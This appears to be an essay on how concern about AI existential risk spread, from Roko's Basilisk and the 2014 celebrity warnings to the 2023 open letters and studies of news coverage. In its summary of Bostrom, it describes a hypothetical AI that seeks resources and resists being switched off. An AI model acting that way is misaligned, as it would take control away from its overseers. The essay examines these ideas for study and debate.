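The British anthropologist Beth Singler studied how people experience worry about AI. She read LessWrong as a silent observer and compared it with a small transhumanist conference where speakers hoped that technology would abolish suffering. She calls LessWrong an example of existential despair and the conference an example of existential hope, and sees anxiety beneath both.

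Her main case is Roko's Basilisk. In 2010 a LessWrong member called Roko argued that a future benevolent superintelligence might punish everyone who had known it was possible but hadn't helped build it. If so, reading the argument would itself put a person at risk. Yudkowsky wrote that the post had done some readers "actual psychological damage", and banned the topic. The ban made the Basilisk famous, and it later spread to Twitter and into a music video. Some people accused its promoters of frightening readers into donating to AI research. The ban fits poorly with that accusation, because Yudkowsky tried to suppress the idea as something that could hurt his own members.

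Singler finds religious patterns in the episode, as did some members, who said they remembered the Basilisk from Sunday school. The resemblance is one of form and leaves open whether the fear is reasonable. She also chose the strangest episode in the forum's history. A study of an ordinary week on LessWrong would be duller, with probably less despair and more mathematical discussion.

Spencer Kaplan, of Yale, studied the people who build AI systems. He planned to follow AI researchers in the Bay Area at work and outside it, according to the Wenner-Gren Foundation's *Spencer Marc Kaplan*, a grant notice of April 2024. He wanted to see how two imagined futures shape their lives, one in which humanity flourishes and one in which AI destroys civilisation. The notice's summary calls the technology harmful, a judgement that a strict constructionist would leave to the people under study. *Spencer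 Kaplan*, a later profile from NYU's Institute for Public Knowledge, adds that these developers often describe the systems they build as beyond comprehension and control. If they also talk this way among themselves, the worry is not just a performance by executives for reporters.

### Paying for an audience

The network has recently begun to pay for publicity, which it long did without. Some of the same donors help fund the Tarbell fellowship, which places journalists in newsrooms to cover AI. Transformer depends on Coefficient Giving but still criticises its funder's circle, so even the case against insularity comes from inside the network. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* complains that safety work traditionally "excluded the public by design" and favoured people with direct access to power, which is a fair definition of insider claims-making.

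In April 2026 The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the Frame Fellowship was trying to change this by gathering online video makers in Berkeley and advising them on how to tell their followers that AI could wipe out humankind. The video makers normally covered subjects such as romance novels, climate change or tech tips. One of the speakers, Jeffrey Ladish, had three years earlier supervised the Llama post, which was written for readers who knew what fine-tuning was.

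## The celebrity warnings of 2014 and 2015

In 2014, famous people brought the worry about AI risk to a mass public at almost no expense, whereas the Frame Fellowship has to pay for its audience. Between April 2014 and January 2015, the cosmologist Stephen Hawking, the carmaker Elon Musk and the Microsoft founder Bill Gates all said publicly that AI might become dangerous. The first academic version of the publicity account, by Vassilis Galanos, starts from these months.

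### From a film to an open letter

The film *Transcendence*, in which Johnny Depp plays a scientist who becomes a computer, opened in April 2014. That weekend the Huffington Post ran *Transcending Complacency on Superintelligent Machines* (2014), an opinion piece by Hawking, the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. According to Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* (2017), the New York Times and other American papers had turned it down. The Independent published a slightly different version on 1 May as *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, and later accounts usually cite that version.

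The four authors wrote that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history, and might also be the last. They argued that no physical law prevents particles from being arranged to compute better than a human brain does, and that a machine with superhuman intelligence could repeatedly improve its own design. They added that if aliens sent word that they would arrive in a few decades, humanity would hardly reply "call us when you get here", yet that was roughly how it was treating AI. In Best's terms, the grounds were as serious as they could be, but the conclusion was a mild request for more research and for everyone to think about what they could do.

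In July 2014, Oxford University Press published *Superintelligence* by Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who had popularised the paperclip maximiser. Bostrom argued, in outline, that a machine able to improve itself might pass from human ability to something far greater before anyone could react. Since intelligence does not, in his view, bring good values with it, the machine could pursue almost any goal. Whatever the goal, it would seek resources and try to avoid being switched off, a tendency called instrumental convergence, and it would do so at humanity's expense if necessary. Its makers would therefore have to get its goals right before switching it on.

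Bostrom says in the preface that he wrote with an earlier version of himself in mind as the reader, and concedes that this might be a small market. The book nevertheless made the New York Times list of best-selling science books within weeks. Academic reviews took longer. Miles Brundage, then at Arizona State University, submitted his review, *Taking superintelligence seriously* (2015), to the journal *Futures* in September 2014, and it appeared the following August, long after the headlines.

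Musk recommended the book on Twitter in August 2014 and added that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". At MIT in October, he said that "with artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon". In December, Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". Gates wrote on Reddit in late January 2015 that he agreed with Musk and did not understand why some people were unconcerned.

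The October, December and January remarks were all answers to questions, which makes them look less like a campaign. Musk had spent an hour on stage talking about space travel when a student asked him about AI, as Tegmark recalls in a passage of *Life 3.0* reprinted in the blog post *Too Short for a Blog Post, Too Long for a Tweet 503* (2025). The BBC had asked Hawking about new software for his speech system. Gates was taking questions from the public on any subject. Musk also kept returning to the theme without prompting, so he came closer to campaigning than the other two.

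Attention in one public arena then increased attention in others, as Hilgartner and Bosk's model predicts. In January 2015 nearly 200 public intellectuals answered the website Edge.org's annual question, which was about machines that think. MIRI's *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI* quotes the prompt, which cited Bostrom's book and the international headlines about Hawking.

### Galanos on "expanding experts"

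Before he gave the Edinburgh talk on AI as existential risk, Galanos had written a master's thesis on how the online press portrayed AI and robots. He then published *Exploring expanding expertise* (2019), a chronology of warnings that intellectuals, scientists and entrepreneurs made in the press from 2014 to 2018. He used the chronology to show how one warning led to another, and looked for the warnings' influence in policy documents from Britain, the European Union and the United States.

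Galanos calls these speakers "expanding experts". They have expertise in their own fields, such as black holes for Hawking and rockets and cars for Musk, but they extend its authority to AI, where Galanos finds their knowledge questionable. He also found that AI specialists were largely absent from the debate, and he recommended that governments bring them into policymaking. The futurist Martin Ford (2018) likewise writes in *Architects of Intelligence* that none of the very prominent public figures who had weighed in was an AI expert, and he names Musk, Hawking and Henry Kissinger.

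The policy argument in Galanos's doctoral thesis, *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), centres on three October 2016 documents from the House of Commons science and technology committee, a policy department of the European Parliament, and a committee of the White House's National Science and Technology Council. Galanos says that all three called for close attention to the ethics and law of AI and robotics, including cases where a system gets out of control. He found that their drafters had consulted few AI specialists, while prestigious commentators with little or no expertise had visibly influenced what the documents said about existential harm.

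Corinne Cath and colleagues had already compared the three reports and concluded that the drafters had probably worked independently. They attributed the coincidence to the revival of AI itself, while Galanos suspected another cause. Both could be right, since a revival gives governments a reason to write reports and famous people a reason to talk about AI.

The European case gives him the most support. A draft that the European Parliament's legal affairs committee circulated in May 2016 warned that AI might outgrow human intellect within a few decades and so threaten humanity's ability to ensure "the survival of the species". The draft was about liability for robots, but this warning shared Hawking's theme. The Parliament dropped the phrase before it voted in February 2017, and kept only a remark that AI might surpass human intellect in the long term.

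The American report is harder to fit into his account. It discussed superintelligence, then sided with the private-sector experts who thought that general AI was at least decades away, and concluded that such long-term concerns should have little impact on current policy. The celebrities may have put the subject on the agenda, but they lost the argument. Galanos's own comparison also suggests that their influence was limited, because the three governments wanted quite different things. The Americans mainly wanted research and industry to work together, the Europeans wanted early regulation and advisory boards, and the British wanted to coordinate regulation with industrial development. One might have expected each government to take its position even without Musk's warnings.

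His thesis also complicates the complaint that experts were missing from the debate. Between 2017 and 2019 he interviewed 25 AI specialists based in Britain. They acknowledged that specialists had little part in making policy about their own work, yet showed little will to change that. Many said that hype could harm their research, but many also admitted to exaggerating slightly to win grants. So the celebrities did not push out the specialists, who had mostly stayed out of the debate, and the attention may even have helped some specialists get funding.

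### Which expertise counts?

Russell complicates the argument about expertise because he co-wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard textbook in the field, and signed the article that opens the chronology. Ford's list consists only of famous non-experts because it leaves Russell out, although Ford interviews him later in the same book. One member of the older forum community, who had met Russell as a student, was startled to see his signature and gave little weight to the physicists because they were well outside their own area. This member made Galanos's objection within weeks of the article's publication, but thought Russell's signature answered it.

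Another question is what an expert on this subject would need to know. Galanos draws on a line of sociology, associated with Harry Collins and Robert Evans, that separates people who can contribute to a technical field from people who can only discuss it competently. Programmers rank highest by that test, but the claim at issue concerns machines that nobody has built. Luke Muehlhauser, then the director of MIRI, made this point in *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence*, published by the World Economic Forum in December 2014. He wrote that AI scientists are experts at building practical systems, not at forecasting decades ahead, and that their record of predicting progress in AI is mixed at best.

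Muehlhauser had an interest in saying so, because his institute employed few people whom a computer science department would have considered colleagues. But his point also counts against the celebrities, who were no better at forecasting. It also weakens Galanos's recommendation a little. Specialists can usefully tell a committee what present systems do, but this does not settle whether later systems could escape control.

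### What happened on Twitter and in the newspapers

In *The role of experts in the public perception of risk of artificial intelligence* (2020), Hugo Neri and Fabio Cozman of the University of São Paulo studied the same period using Twitter data from 2007 to 2018 and a theory called the social amplification of risk. According to this theory, a hazard reaches most people as a signal that normally starts with an accident. Journalists, officials and other intermediaries strengthen or weaken the signal, so public alarm can grow or shrink even if the hazard does not change.

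No accident set off the public concern about AI. Neri and Cozman found that the risk people associated with AI was mostly existential, that this association became popular only after the fourth quarter of 2014, and that it came from experts taking public positions. The timing fits the publicity account very well, because Musk made his demon remark in October and Hawking gave his BBC interview in December. Galanos agrees about what set off the attention but would not call either man an expert on AI.

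Nerlich (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, searched a press database for articles that mentioned both AI and "existential risk". She found more than 2,000 in English since 2005, but the number rose sharply only from around 2017. British newspapers published about 200 of them between 2007 and June 2023, or roughly one a month. These numbers suggest that the celebrity warnings of 2014 and 2015 had little effect on how often newspapers discussed AI as an existential risk.

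The search term probably explains much of the difference. "Existential risk" is a specialist term, and a reporter could report Hawking's warning about the end of the human race without using it. Twitter has the opposite bias, because Musk is among its best-known users and short, frightening sentences spread easily there. Neither source measures worry, since a person who shares a headline about demons may be frightened, amused or bored.

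Nerlich's survey also shows that the press was covering AI risk before 2014. In 2012 the Astronomer Royal Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, which some tabloids called a centre for "Terminator studies". The centre and Rees dominated British coverage for some time afterwards. In January 2015 the computer scientist Nigel Shadbolt argued in The Guardian that quite stupid programs could become an existential risk if people used them on a large enough scale. According to Nerlich, hardly anyone else was saying this.

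### Where the celebrities got their ideas

The Independent article credits the idea of self-improving machines to the mathematician Irving Good, who described it in 1965, and the word "singularity" to the novelist Vernor Vinge. It also criticizes how little serious research goes on outside four small non-profit institutes: the Cambridge centre, Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, MIRI, and the new Future of Life Institute. All four existed before the article, and MIRI had been at work for 14 years.

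The authors had ties to these institutes. Moss (2014), in a notice for Cambridge's philosophy faculty, pointed out that Hawking, Tegmark and Russell sat on the Cambridge centre's advisory board. Tegmark had also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, and all four authors belonged to its scientific advisory board. The Independent's notes on the authors listed their university posts, prizes and books but none of these connections, so readers of the newspaper could not have known that all four were helping to run or advise an institute they recommended. The Future of Humanity Institute said on its website that the article had cited its work.

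This partly supports the publicity account, since people with a stake in the field were using a film and a famous name to win it attention. But that account requires the publicity to come before the concern, and the institutes were already worried when celebrities brought the issue to the public. The clearest example is Musk's August tweet, in which he recommended a book and then gave a warning.

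There is also some evidence that AI scientists outside this circle were thinking about the danger before the coverage. Muehlhauser pointed to a survey of the most-cited living AI scientists, which Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller had sent out in 2013, a year before *Transcendence*. On average, respondents gave a probability of 8 per cent to an "existential catastrophe" if someone built machines that could do most human jobs, and 40 per cent to an "on balance good" outcome, which they rated most likely. Only 29 of 100 scientists replied, and people who already took the subject seriously may have been more likely to answer, so the survey cannot show that the worry was common, but it does show that a few leading researchers were willing to estimate the risk before the press coverage.

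Muehlhauser wrote his article because he thought the coverage had distorted his own side's argument. He explained that the case for worrying did not depend on such machines arriving soon, and that he and Bostrom expected them later than most AI scientists did. The danger he described was a machine indifferent to people, like the paperclip maximiser, rather than one that would "wake up" and turn malicious. In Best's terms, Muehlhauser's version was the primary claim and the demon in the newspapers a secondary one. If insiders had only wanted the largest possible audience, they would have had little reason to correct a version that was already attracting it.

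### Puerto Rico

From 2 to 5 January 2015 the Future of Life Institute held a conference on the future of AI at a beach hotel in San Juan. According to the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the organisers wanted frank discussion, so there was "no media present". They also applied the Chatham House Rule, under which people may use what they hear but not say who said it, and didn't announce the conference until it was over. This is the organisers' own account, but nothing in it suggests that they staged the meeting for reporters.

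Tegmark gives a second motive in *Life 3.0*. After the coverage of Musk's demon remark, he concluded that journalists were inadvertently doing the opposite of what he hoped to do in Puerto Rico. He wanted people who disagreed about AI to find common ground, but newspapers earned more by quoting each side's most provocative remark and leaving the sides angry with each other.

Nearly 80 people are named in the group photograph. Attendees included the three founders of DeepMind, Google's general counsel, Yudkowsky and several of his colleagues, and Ilya Sutskever, who helped to found OpenAI at the end of that year. Most of the programme dealt with jobs, law and how soon human-level AI might arrive. On the Sunday afternoon, Musk and Bostrom spoke in a session on whether an "intelligence explosion" was science or fiction, and Yudkowsky sat on the panel with Shane Legg of DeepMind. One of the session's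 questions was whether "friendly AI" was possible. Yudkowsky's term had passed from the mailing lists to a meeting of the people who ran the industry without newspapers spreading it.

The public part followed about a week later, when the institute released an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". Thousands of people eventually signed it, including Hawking, Musk and many AI researchers. The letter repeats almost word for word the Independent article's passage about civilisation being a product of human intelligence and the huge benefits of having more of it. It does not include the article's next thought, that AI might be humanity's last achievement, or mention extinction. The news site CNET reported that experts had signed a letter "to protect mankind from machines".

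The same people held a closed meeting and issued a public letter within two weeks. The meeting was insider claims-making in Best's sense, aimed at engineers and company founders. The letter's wording suggests that it was meant mainly to attract the signatures of other researchers, who would have been reluctant to sign anything that called AI a demon. But the organizers must have expected reporters to notice Hawking and Musk on the list. The meeting also brought in money from Musk, who gave the institute $10 million for research grants days after the letter.

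The letter is easy to confuse with a second one that the institute released in July 2015, calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. Hawking and Musk signed that too. Nerlich dates the second letter to the start of the year, though the newspaper report she quotes is from August. The July letter did demand something of governments, and it concerned weapons that militaries were already considering.

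### Hinton and the rival schools

In the Edinburgh talk, Galanos replaced the contrast between celebrities and absent experts with a range of groups, from "singularitarians", who expect machines to outgrow humanity, to "job-displacementarians", who expect them to take people's work. The specialists are also divided between symbolic AI researchers, who write explicit rules for a machine to reason with, and connectionists, who build neural networks that learn from examples.

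The symbolic researchers remembered the "AI winters", when funders lost patience with inflated promises, and many criticised talk of existential risk. They also dismissed connectionism as advanced statistics. Connectionists had long avoided the label "AI", partly because it raised expectations they could not meet. They began using it again after the internet supplied enough data to make neural networks work.

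Galanos gives a large role to Geoffrey Hinton, the best-known connectionist, who embraced the label "AI" again and later became a prominent voice on existential risk. Galanos argues that Hinton helped make "AI" mean neural networks, and that this shaped the European Union's AI Act, which regulates systems by their perceived risks. The dates support only part of this argument, because the European Commission's draft already sorted AI into four levels of risk in 2021, two years before Hinton left Google and began warning the press. He could have influenced later amendments, but not that basic design.

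Hinton's views had also changed less than his public role. In November 2015 The New Yorker printed a long profile of Bostrom by Raffi Khatchadourian, who had watched him talk with Hinton at a meeting in London. Hinton told Bostrom that he was in the hopeless camp, because he thought political systems would use AI to terrorise people. Asked why he went on with the research, he said that the prospect of discovery was "too sweet". He did not expect human-level AI for decades. By 2023 the main changes were that he expected it sooner and was willing to say so to reporters.

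He is also not an expanding expert, since few people alive know more about neural networks. The 2019 argument, that the alarm came from people who did not understand the technology, therefore does not apply to him. The later version fits his case better because it treats expertise as one of the things the groups are fighting over. On that view, a government that wants to consult "AI experts" has to choose between them.

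### Why the chronology begins in 2014

Galanos gives good evidence that the celebrity warnings drew attention to AI risk. Famous people spoke, the press repeated them, and officials were soon writing about machines out of control, in at least one case in strikingly similar words. However, his chronology starts in 2014 because that is when the celebrities began to speak, so it leaves out worries that people held in 2004. He did ask other researchers to study the new institutes and their links with the celebrities, where the earlier part of the story lies.

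The publicity has affected how people remember the beginning of concern about AI risk. The chair of Britain's parliamentary Joint Committee on Human Rights invoked Hawking when he opened a hearing on AI, years after Hawking's death. At another of the committee's hearings, Kay Firth-Butterfield, who became an AI ethics officer in 2014, said that at the time "it was probably only Stephen Hawking and a few of us" who were thinking about these issues. LessWrong, a forum where people discussed AI risk, was already five years old by then.

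## The two open letters of 2023

The Future of Life Institute had kept its 2015 letter mild enough for almost any AI researcher to sign. In March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the institute asked AI companies to stop building systems more powerful than GPT-4. Two months later, the Center for AI Safety published a warning about human extinction with almost no demands, and the heads of the leading AI companies signed it.

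### What each letter asked for

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter is dated 22 March. Newspapers reported it a week later, when more than 1,100 people had signed, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The letter asked for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. According to Fortune (2023), it also asked governments for liability rules, more public money for safety research and new regulators.

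The Future of Life Institute explained in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it did not want to ban AI research in general or remove existing products from the market. Its demand applied only to the few organisations able to train a model bigger than GPT-4.

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* followed on 30 May. In one 22-word sentence, the signatories asked the world to treat "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Statement on AI Extinction Signed by AGI Labs, Top Academics*, a notice for effective altruists, listed the neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among the signatories. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic also signed. None of the three had signed the pause letter, whose proposed pause would have halted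 their companies' main project.

Different organisations wrote the two open letters of 2023, and the letters make quite different claims. The Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) nevertheless described experts as having come together "again", as if the second letter continued the first.

### Two claims compared

Most of the pause letter gives reasons for a pause. It describes an "out-of-control race" to build systems that nobody, not even their builders, can understand or reliably control. It then asks whether to let machines flood the media with propaganda, to automate every job, to develop minds that might replace humans, and to risk losing control of civilisation. Only the last two questions are about existential risk, so a reader who cared about propaganda or jobs could find a reason to sign in the first two.

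"Pause Giant AI Experiments," the Future of Life Institute's letter, gave two reasons for a pause. It argued that powerful AI should wait until people were confident that its effects would be good and its risks manageable, and that unelected technology executives should not make such large decisions. It also answered "That point is now" to OpenAI's statement that it might at some point be important to get independent review before training future systems.

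The letter's conclusion set a threshold and a minimum period, so anyone could check whether the labs complied. The labs did not, and AlgorithmWatch points out that none of the executives who signed the letter complied either.

The May statement gives hardly any grounds for its claim, with no mechanism, probability, date or culprit. Its warrant is the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, which readers already accepted as matters for governments. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, added that the public had not been paying attention to pandemics before COVID-19. The statement concludes that reducing the risk of extinction should be a priority, but it does not require anyone in particular to act. A chief executive could sign it and still train a larger model without contradicting it, which is probably one reason so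 many executives signed.

The statement's intended audience is less clear. According to its preamble, the statement was meant to make it easier to voice concern about the most severe risks and to create "common knowledge", a game theory term for something that everyone knows and knows that everyone else knows. This sounds like a message to colleagues who had been worrying in private. The notice for effective altruists expressed the hope of bringing the subject into the "overton window", the range of opinions that people can voice in politics without seeming odd. But Hendrycks told the Australian broadcaster ABC, in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*, that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are". The preamble supports the vernacular account because it assumes that experts were already worried, while Hendrycks's remark is plainly claims-making for the public.

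### Why people signed the pause letter

In the spring of 2023, Struckman and Kupiec, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked signatories of the pause letter what they had meant by signing. For *Why They're Worried* (2023), they emailed the first hundred signatories whose addresses they could find, along with nearly every early signatory connected to MIT. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions, some of them written answers on a form, and spoke to 21 signatories. They wrote the paper for a course, and it has not been peer reviewed.

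Hardly any of the signatories who explained their reasons had expected the letter to bring about a pause. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" of it. Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter. These signatories wanted developers, regulators or the public to pay attention, and Baeza-Yates thought the main names on the list meant the letter might have an impact. Peter Reiner, a professor at the University of British Columbia, thought it gave companies some cover for being cautious.

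Only a few interviewees shared the letter's existential focus. One was the programmer James Koppel, who said that people should not build powerful AI if it had even a 1 per cent chance of wiping out humanity. Most of the others feared what people were already doing with AI or soon would be. Vardi expected phishing emails to become more numerous and more convincing. Benjamin Rosman, who runs a robotics laboratory in Johannesburg, worried about criminals cloning a voice to fake a kidnapping. Camilo Rojas of MIT disliked products that presented a chatbot as a personal coach, because people become attached to coaches. Phillip Isola, also of MIT, was most worried about weapons. Most interviewees mentioned job losses.

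Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics in Bristol, was angry about the pay of content moderators in poor countries, who look at disturbing material all day without psychological support. He was also one of the very few to raise environmental concerns. He compared the 50 kilowatts DeepMind's AlphaGo used to play Go with the egg sandwich a human player needs.

The signatories all thought the companies were moving too fast, and many were disturbed that nobody could explain how the systems worked. Andrew Barto, a founder of reinforcement learning (training a machine by reward), said that a civil engineer with a new kind of bridge would not simply build one and let the public try it out. The signatories largely agreed that development should slow down, but differed over what harm they expected.

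Koppel said the letter was meant to get as many people as possible on board with some common ground. Seeking common ground is an effective way to collect signatures, but it makes them hard to interpret. The institute's page gives a total of 31,810, while Struckman and Kupiec put it above 50,000 after less than two months, perhaps because they included names that the institute had not checked. Neither figure shows how many people feared extinction, although a reader who saw the list beside the text could easily take it as a count of those who did.

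Struckman and Kupiec admit that their interview sample was small and self-selected. The timing may also have affected the answers. Most of the interviews took place in late April, after critics had spent a month attacking the letter as science fiction, so some signatories had a reason to distance themselves from its more dramatic passages. Signatures on the May statement are better evidence of concern about extinction, even though some signatories may have thought it very unlikely, because the statement is about nothing else.

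The interviews partly support both accounts of AI risk. The signatories wanted publicity and said so, but their worries came from their own work and reading, not from the letter. The press received a single worry about runaway machines, which most of the people interviewed did not hold in that form.

### Speeches and news stories

The May statement was short enough to quote in a speech. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) points out that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the statement's warning about the "risk of extinction from AI" in her annual address to the European Parliament on 13 September 2023. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, quoted the statement in a speech that October, days before he hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, but added that people did not need to lose sleep over the risk. Neither leader took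 up the demand for a pause.

AlgorithmWatch adds that von der Leyen praised voluntary rules designed by American AI companies within seconds of her warning, and that a few months later she pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act. It also attributes the statement to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, who signed it but did not publish it. A European Parliament committee was already writing about the survival of the human species in 2016, so AlgorithmWatch oversimplifies when it says that policymakers had used "AI risks" to mean only proven risks until a few years earlier.

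Some politicians were not persuaded. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* summarises a report by a committee of Britain's House of Lords. The committee accepted that catastrophe was possible, but thought apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and did not want them to distract policymakers from more immediate issues.

If the letters had made extinction the main story about AI, news coverage should show it. For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected links to 1.2 million English-language online articles that mentioned AI between January 2022 and October 2024. They kept only those from national news outlets whose political leaning a rating site had assessed. Paywalls and dead links prevented most of the downloads, leaving 42,853 articles from 27 countries.

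They used OpenAI's model GPT-4o to find the articles that reported harm from AI and to summarise each harm. This left 16,312 articles with 47,731 harms. Two of the researchers sorted a sample of 1,060 harms by hand into categories, and the model then sorted the rest. It did only moderately well, so they analysed just the six categories in which it had found at least 70 per cent of the cases the two researchers had put there.

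| Kind of harm | Share of the 16,312 articles | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | 50.6% | Job losses, election misinformation |
| Legal and rights-related | 32.9% | Privacy violations, discrimination |
| Cognitive | 14.2% | Over-reliance on AI, damage to self-worth |
| Content safety | 8.3% | Sexual images made without consent |
| Existential | 7.2% | Loss of control, human extinction |
| Environmental | 1.9% | Energy and water use |

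An article could count in more than one row. Existential risk was somewhat more common in right-leaning outlets (9.1 per cent) than in left-leaning ones (6.8 per cent), and least common in African media.

So reporters wrote about jobs and misinformation far more often than about extinction. However, the study counts a passing mention of extinction the same as a front-page story about it. It also combines nearly three years of coverage, so it cannot show whether coverage of existential risk increased after the letters. Coverage in the many large newspapers with paywalls may also have been different.

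### The distraction argument

Critics of the letters object mainly that talk of extinction draws attention away from other problems, and the small share of coverage given to extinction does not answer that objection. Within days of the pause letter, researchers who study present harms complained that it gave too much attention to speculative ones. In a June 2023 editorial, the journal *Nature* told readers to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. It argued that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages investment and weakens the case for regulating the industry, and compared talk of doomsday to "a magician's sleight of hand". It also complained that a narrow group of executives and technologists dominated the debate. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), questioned the credibility of people who invest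 heavily in AI and then warn that it might end humanity.

A more practical version concerns money and staff. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) describes how critics see the existential-risk side as better organised, more successful at recruiting students, and better at getting sympathetic people into influential positions. On this view, regulators, academics and funders therefore spend less on harms that are already happening. This is the strongest version because it gives a mechanism and doesn't depend on anyone's motives. It also fits Hilgartner and Bosk's model of problems competing for limited space.

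In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues set out the premises of the argument that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms. The first premise is that such talk increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy debates, allows companies to steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for systems that don't exist yet. The second is that if it has these effects, it distracts from present harms. For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

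They find little support for the argument. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment boom, and executives have long dominated policy debates in other industries. As for legislation, California's governor Gavin Newsom signed several laws on deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk from the largest models. Risto Uuk, a co-author, works at the Future of Life Institute, which drafted the pause letter.

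The California example is weaker evidence than it looks. Bareis and colleagues report that the Center for AI Safety helped draft SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed. Legislators had to read, amend and debate it, and they could have spent that time on something else. The deepfake laws show that legislators still addressed present harms, but nobody knows whether they would have spent more time on them without SB 1047.

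Huw Price, a co-founder of the Cambridge centre for existential risk, replied directly to the *Nature* editorial in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023). He argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Emergency rooms, for example, accept many false alarms about heart attacks because a missed one can be fatal. Anyone who wants to set existential risk aside therefore has to meet a very high standard of proof, which he thinks the editorial did not try to do.

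Price makes a good case for studying the risk, but the critics could accept all of it and still object to how attention is divided. He concedes that time and money are finite, and proposes that the same people work on near and distant risks together. This would help where the two have similar remedies. Independent testing, for example, applies to both, but removing racial bias from training data would probably do little to stop a machine from escaping control.

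### Testing it on newspaper readers

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, examined a part of the argument that experiments can test. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports three online survey experiments from the first half of 2024, with 10,800 participants. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance.

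Participants in the three main treatment groups each saw five headlines with short opening texts about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers started from real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone the same across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later studies, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter.

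The existential headlines made people more worried about existential risk. On a five-point scale, ratings of AI's capability to cause it rose by 0.28 points in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of immediate harms also rose by 0.18 points in the first study, though they should have fallen if the headlines distracted readers from those harms. In the third study this rise was smaller and no longer significant once the researchers corrected for the number of tests. In every group of that study, people rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

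In the second study, however, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction, this difference just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.051). There was no such drop in the larger third study, so chance is a reasonable explanation, but "no consistent evidence of distraction" would describe the findings better than the title does.

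The method also makes distraction hard to detect. Distraction means choosing one thing over another, but a person who rates each risk separately can rate them all highly. Hoes and Gilardi asked participants to rank problems in the first two studies, but their published conclusion is based on the separate ratings. By 2024, everyone in the control group had also lived through a year of headlines about AI, so five more headlines would not make much difference.

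Even a perfect experiment of this kind would not settle the argument about politics. A survey respondent can worry about extinction without worrying less about biased hiring software, but a parliamentary committee has a fixed number of hearing days and a minister's office has limited staff to draft bills. A legislator could be as worried about bias as before and still spend the autumn on a summit about extinction because other governments are sending delegations. Lobbyists, officials and party leaders also help decide what gets debated, and the average voter's opinion may have little influence.

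Concern about extinction could also have the opposite effect, by leading a government to create an AI institute whose staff then look at fraud and bias as well. To find out which happened, researchers would have to count hearings, amendments and budgets before and after May 2023, and compare them with the same counts from a legislature where the letters got little notice. One small clue comes from Allaham and colleagues, who started with a list of risks that other researchers had compiled from eight government policies and sixteen company policies, and had to add existential risk because it was missing. In those documents, at least, concern about extinction had not displaced all other risks.

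### Three definitions of the problem

The distraction argument treats existential risk and present harms as rivals for the same attention. A third group thinks the real problem is the people who worry. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares one manifesto from each of the three groups: MIRI's *The Problem* (2025), the investor Marc Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), and DAIR's *Research Philosophy* (2022). It covers the future each text describes, the social order it favours, the role it gives to science, and how much control it leaves to people.

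| | MIRI | Andreessen | DAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is wrong | Companies are racing towards AI that would disempower or kill everyone | Fear, stagnation and regulation hold technology back | Technology follows market demand and entrenches inequality |
| Who should act | Governments, by international agreement | Entrepreneurs and engineers in free markets | Affected communities, as paid partners in research |
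| What they should do | Create an "off switch" for AI development | Build more, and faster | Refuse to build harmful systems |

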